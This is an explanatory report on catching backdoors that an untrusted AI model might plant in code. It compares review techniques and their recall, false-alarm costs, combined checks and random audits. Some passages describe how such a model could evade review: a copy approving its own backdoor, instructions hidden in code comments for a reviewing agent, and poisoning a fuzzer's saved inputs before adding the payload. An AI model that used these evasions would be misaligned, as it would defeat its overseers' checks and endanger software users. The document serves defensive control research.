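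Rewriting code from examples of its inputs and results may also remove security precautions. A careful login function erases the password from memory after checking it, and takes the same time to reject every wrong password so that an attacker can't learn anything from the delay. These precautions don't change the result, so they don't appear in the examples, and a trusted model working from those examples would have no more reason to include them than to include a backdoor. The new function would still pass tests that compare only results, so someone who knows what a login function needs would have to put the precautions in the specification.

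## What does each technique cost, and which should be used together?

For changes to an existing program, a sensible combination is to compare each new version with the previous one, have an AI model read the changes that tests don't reach, and try to produce a witness input for anything suspicious. A new program has no previous version, so a trusted model would have to write reference versions of its most sensitive functions or rewrite those functions. These recommendations are based on separate tests of the individual techniques and on some arithmetic.

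### The figures side by side

| Technique | What it needs | Best available recall | False alarms | Computing and time | Working software lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model reads the program | Only the program | 49% of planted backdoors in machine code | 17% of clean programs | $0.69, 11 minutes | None |
| AI system produces a witness input | A sandbox and a rule for what counts as wrong | 86% of planted flaws, for seven systems together | No rate available | About $152 per task | None |
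| Comparison with itself (ROSA) | A program that runs, and sample inputs | 87% of runs | About seven inputs to check per program | Up to 8 hours on 8 processor cores | None |
| Comparison with the previous version (Lily) | A trusted earlier version and a harness | 90% of runs on commits | 0.2% of runs on commits | 10 minutes on 4 cores | None |
| Comparison with a reference | A trusted model that can do the task | 75% of runs, on short programs with ordinary bugs | 2 of 40 correct programs, over ten runs | Writing a second program | None |
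| Resampling | More samples from the untrusted model | Malicious text among the top five strings for 98% of prompts | No rate available | About a cent for five short functions | Unusual correct versions, if the majority wins |
| Rewriting (Lexo) | A trusted model and a small component | Removed the malicious code from all 8 components | Raises no alarms | 31 minutes, under 10 cents | 61 of 147 components had no correct replacement |

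Most of these recall figures can't be compared because they come from different tasks. Only ROSA and Lily were tested on the same 13 backdoors, and ROSA had no source code or earlier version to work from. The figures for references and witness inputs come mostly from ordinary flaws, and both would probably be much lower for a secret customer code. The 98% for resampling is the highest percentage in the table but perhaps the least useful, because the malicious text was so conspicuous.

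If one program in 10,000 has a backdoor, Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost about $14,000 for each backdoor it found by reading. Assuming processor time costs five cents per core-hour, Lily would cost about $370 for each backdoored commit it caught, and ROSA about $37,000 for each backdoored program. Lily is so much cheaper than ROSA because each run uses about a hundredth of the processor time of a full ROSA run.

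### When backdoors are rare

False alarms are usually a bigger cost than computing. Let b be the share of changes that contain a backdoor, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. Then:

```
share of alarms that are real = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
```

The table applies this to a million changes, 100 of them backdoored. Its figures rest on the rough assumption that the AI models' results on whole programs also hold for single changes.

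| Check | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily on commits (90% recall, 0.2% false alarms) | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Lily on releases (83%, 4.3%) | 83 | 43,000 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (49%, 17%) | 49 | 170,000 | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (49%, about 25%) | 49 | 250,000 | 0.02% |
| A model that met the 0.001% target (49%, 0.001%) | 49 | 10 | 83% |

The last row shows why Grabowski and colleagues want such a low false alarm rate. For half of GPT-5.2-Codex's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate must be about one in 22,000. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 65,000 clean runs with no alarms, and the model has had about 24 clean runs.

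A check can be worth using even when only 4% of its alarms are real. If each of Lily's alarms took two minutes to examine, as ROSA's did, reviewers would spend about 46 minutes per backdoor found. At the same rate, Claude Opus 4.6's alarms would take them about 170 hours per backdoor.

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a reviewer's finding is worth reporting:

```
value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
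```

Suppose it costs $5 to check an alarm, and a false alarm costs another $50 in delays. Then one of Lily's alarms on a commit is worth reporting if a backdoor would do more than about $1,200 of damage. For Claude Opus 4.6, the damage would have to exceed about $280,000. A backdoor in a bank's login system could easily do that much damage, but one in a hobby project probably wouldn't.

The rate of one in 10,000 is only an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If an untrusted model put a backdoor in one in 100 changes, about 82% of Lily's alarms would be real.

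### What a confirmed witness input changes

A reviewer can remove many false alarms by asking for an input that triggers the suspected backdoor and running the code on it. Suppose this test confirms 80% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. Lily's alarms on the million commits would then shrink to 72 real and 20 false ones, so 78% would be real instead of 4%. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 39 real and 2,500 false alarms would remain, so only 1.5% would be real. It raises so many false alarms that even a 1% error rate in the test is too high.

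The error rate depends on what the reviewer accepts as proof. Even Lily's false alarms come with an input that makes the program do something new, so to confirm an alarm, the reviewer also has to show that the new behaviour breaks a rule.

Reviewers should examine the confirmed alarms first, but they shouldn't dismiss the rest, because that would clear backdoors like the one in XZ Utils.

### Review systems that run the code

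The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic, which has used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for accidental vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. For most reports, Anthropic or an outside security company reproduces the problem before telling the project's maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated as high or critical severity. They judged 90.6% to be real, and 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity.

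That is far better than 4%, but partly because accidental vulnerabilities are much more common than backdoors. If the same model were used to find only deliberate backdoors, a much smaller share of its findings would probably be real.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questions the high rate. About five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicates. Another 2,096 reported findings were still waiting for a fix, and many of those may be real, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Garrity's figures on severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Running an input can prove that a flaw exists, but someone who knows the software may still have to decide how severe it is.

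People's time is now the main limit. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly, and a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of repairs for 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability as a "candidate" before anyone reviews it, so the much larger candidate totals are a poor measure of useful work.

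The cost in money is harder to estimate. The closest available figure is about $6,600 for each planted flaw, from the AI Cyber Challenge.

#### Meta's tests for risky changes

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is closer to checking code before a project accepts it. A language model writes tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. The system runs overnight on spare computers and checks only changes that another tool has scored as high-risk.

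In the more successful of its two modes, the model infers what a change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. It then writes versions of the old code with those mistakes, along with tests that detect them, and the system runs the tests on the real change. This mode produced a failing test for 7.9% of the changes. The other mode, in which the model treats the change itself as a bug, did so for 4.0%.

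Most of the failures were false alarms, because honest changes are often meant to alter what a program does. Fixed rules and a group of language models therefore scored each failure, and discarding the lowest-scoring ones reduced human review by about 70%.

The team contacted engineers about 41 of the failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious problems for users. An engineer could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes at most, because the team began by only describing the changed behaviour and asking whether it was expected. With about four false alarms for each real bug, engineers spent perhaps a quarter of an hour on false alarms per bug found. That excludes the team's own work, which included examining 600 failures by hand.

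Asking the author whether a change was intended wouldn't work if the author were an untrusted model, because it could answer yes regardless. Someone else would have to answer the question from the task description.

### Combining checks with different blind spots

Suppose two checks have recalls r1 and r2, and whether one misses a backdoor has nothing to do with whether the other does. A backdoor escapes only if both miss it, so:

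```
joint recall = 1 − (1 − r1) × (1 − r2)
```

Each additional check multiplies the combined miss rate by its own miss rate. A check with 90% recall and another with 49% have a joint recall of 1 − 0.10 × 0.51, or about 95%.

The formula's answer is too high when checks miss the same backdoors. Suppose 30% of backdoors have triggers that no test reaches. A check that relies on tests finds none of these and 90% of the rest, so its overall recall is 63%. An AI reviewer that only reads the code finds 49% of each kind.

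| Checks used | Joint recall by the formula | Actual joint recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks that rely on tests | 86% | 69% |
| Three checks that rely on tests | 95% | 70% |
| One check that relies on tests and one AI reviewer | 81% | 81% |

Test-based checks can't catch more than 70% of backdoors, however many are combined. The AI reviewer is less effective alone than any of these checks, but adding it to one helps much more than adding a second test-based check, because it doesn't need to activate the trigger. The share that tests miss could easily be larger than 30%, since the fuzzer reached only about a third of the changed lines in the commits that Kokkonis and colleagues examined.

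Checks can also do better together than the formula predicts. With the standard sample inputs, ROSA found the backdoor in 149 of 170 runs. Stringer, which lists suspicious strings, found only four of the 17 backdoors, but ten of ROSA's 21 failures were on those four. By Kokkonis and colleagues' figures, using both would therefore have succeeded in 159 runs, or 94%, compared with the 91% the formula predicts. However, reviewers would have had hundreds of extra strings to check.

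Checks can also complement each other by covering different payloads. Comparing the program with a reference would expose the changed salary that ROSA and Lily miss, and could also catch a wrong result that passed from Lamprou and colleagues' examples into a rewritten program.

### When any alarm blocks the code

More checks also mean more false alarms. If a project rejects a change whenever any check objects, and the checks' mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting a clean change is:

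```
1 − (1 − f1) × (1 − f2) × ...
```

Ten checks with a false alarm rate of 1% each would block nearly 10% of clean changes. The next table combines Lily with Gemini 3.1 Pro, again for a million changes with 100 backdoors.

| What blocks a change | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from Lily | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| An alarm from either | 95 | 172,000 | 0.06% |
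| Alarms from both | 44 | 340 | 11% |

Letting Gemini block changes by itself would catch five more backdoors and cause about 170,000 more false alarms. Requiring both alarms would remove most of the false alarms but miss more than half of the backdoors.

Lily's own two conditions work the same way, and better than the formula predicts. If their false alarms on clean commits were independent, both would occur in about 1.4% of runs, but both occurred in 0.2%.

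### Running the cheap checks first

A project can run a cheap check on every change and an expensive one only on the changes the first check flags, instead of blocking every flagged change. Suppose 100 of a million changes contain backdoors, and the cheap check flags 80% of the backdoored changes and 5% of the clean ones. The second check costs $5 per change and catches 90% of the backdoors in the changes it is run on. Running it on all the changes would cost $5 million and find 90 backdoors. Running it only on the flagged changes would cost about $250,000 and find 72.

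The first check needs high recall, because the second can't recover what it misses. In Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative*, DeepSeek V3.2 correctly cleared a clean copy of the load balancer Sozu every time, in seven minutes and for two cents, while Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 45 minutes and $3.31. But DeepSeek found only 12% of the backdoors in Quesma's benchmark, so a system that used it as the first check could never find more than 12% of them.

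A better model may need only a small token budget. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could catch a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. Extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms. However, a smaller budget lowered recall more on model-written code than on human-written code.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that nobody looks again at a change that passes the first check, so an attacker has to fool only the check that takes the least effort to run. Meta's risk score, for example, is learned from earlier code changes and might be low for a backdoor disguised as a small correction, as the one in PHP was.

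An attacker can also undermine the first check before adding the payload. Lily learns what is normal from saved inputs, so the attacker could first add a harmless condition that responds to the secret trigger. The fuzzer would then save inputs that satisfy this condition. When the attacker later adds the payload, those inputs activate it, and Lily treats the result as normal. When Kokkonis and colleagues simulated this by adding 100 such inputs for each backdoor, Lily's recall fell to 54% on commits and 46% on releases.

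A stricter mode, which discards any saved input on which the old and new versions behave differently, brought recall back to 90% and 84%. But it raised the false alarm rate to about 2.5% on commits and 18% on releases. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest using it on a random selection of changes.

Random audits are useful with any first check, because an attacker can't know which changes will get a second look. If a project audits 5% of the changes that pass, a single backdoor has a 5% chance of being audited. If an untrusted model has planted 20, the audits have a 64% chance of including at least one. Finding one would be a good reason to re-examine everything else the model wrote.

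### Can agents replace human reviewers?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents can now replace people in most code review. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and often wait more than a day for a response to their own changes. Earlier research at Microsoft suggests that human reviewers rarely find deep errors in logic. As agents write more code, people have less time for each change and may approve whatever looks right. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review every change, leaving people to handle high-risk changes, new designs and regulated software.

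The argument about people's time is convincing, and Anthropic's backlog supports it. The argument that the agents are reliable is weaker. Monperrus draws on earlier studies rather than a new experiment. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but Becker and colleagues found language models' judgments nondeterministic and hard to verify.

A model may also miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and recommends specialised security models as reviewers. To reduce missed defects more generally, Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree before approving a change. Using different models should help somewhat, as it did with voting, but they still share many mistakes. Requiring unanimous approval also means that a false alarm from any one agent can block the code.

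With an untrusted model, the problem may also be deliberate. A copy of the model that wrote the backdoor could recognise and approve it. The model that wrote it could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code, and Monperrus notes that there is no complete defence against this.

It is safer to let agents take over the search for backdoors than to let them decide that the code has none, because people can check a reported backdoor by running the code on an input, but they can't check an agent's approval that way.
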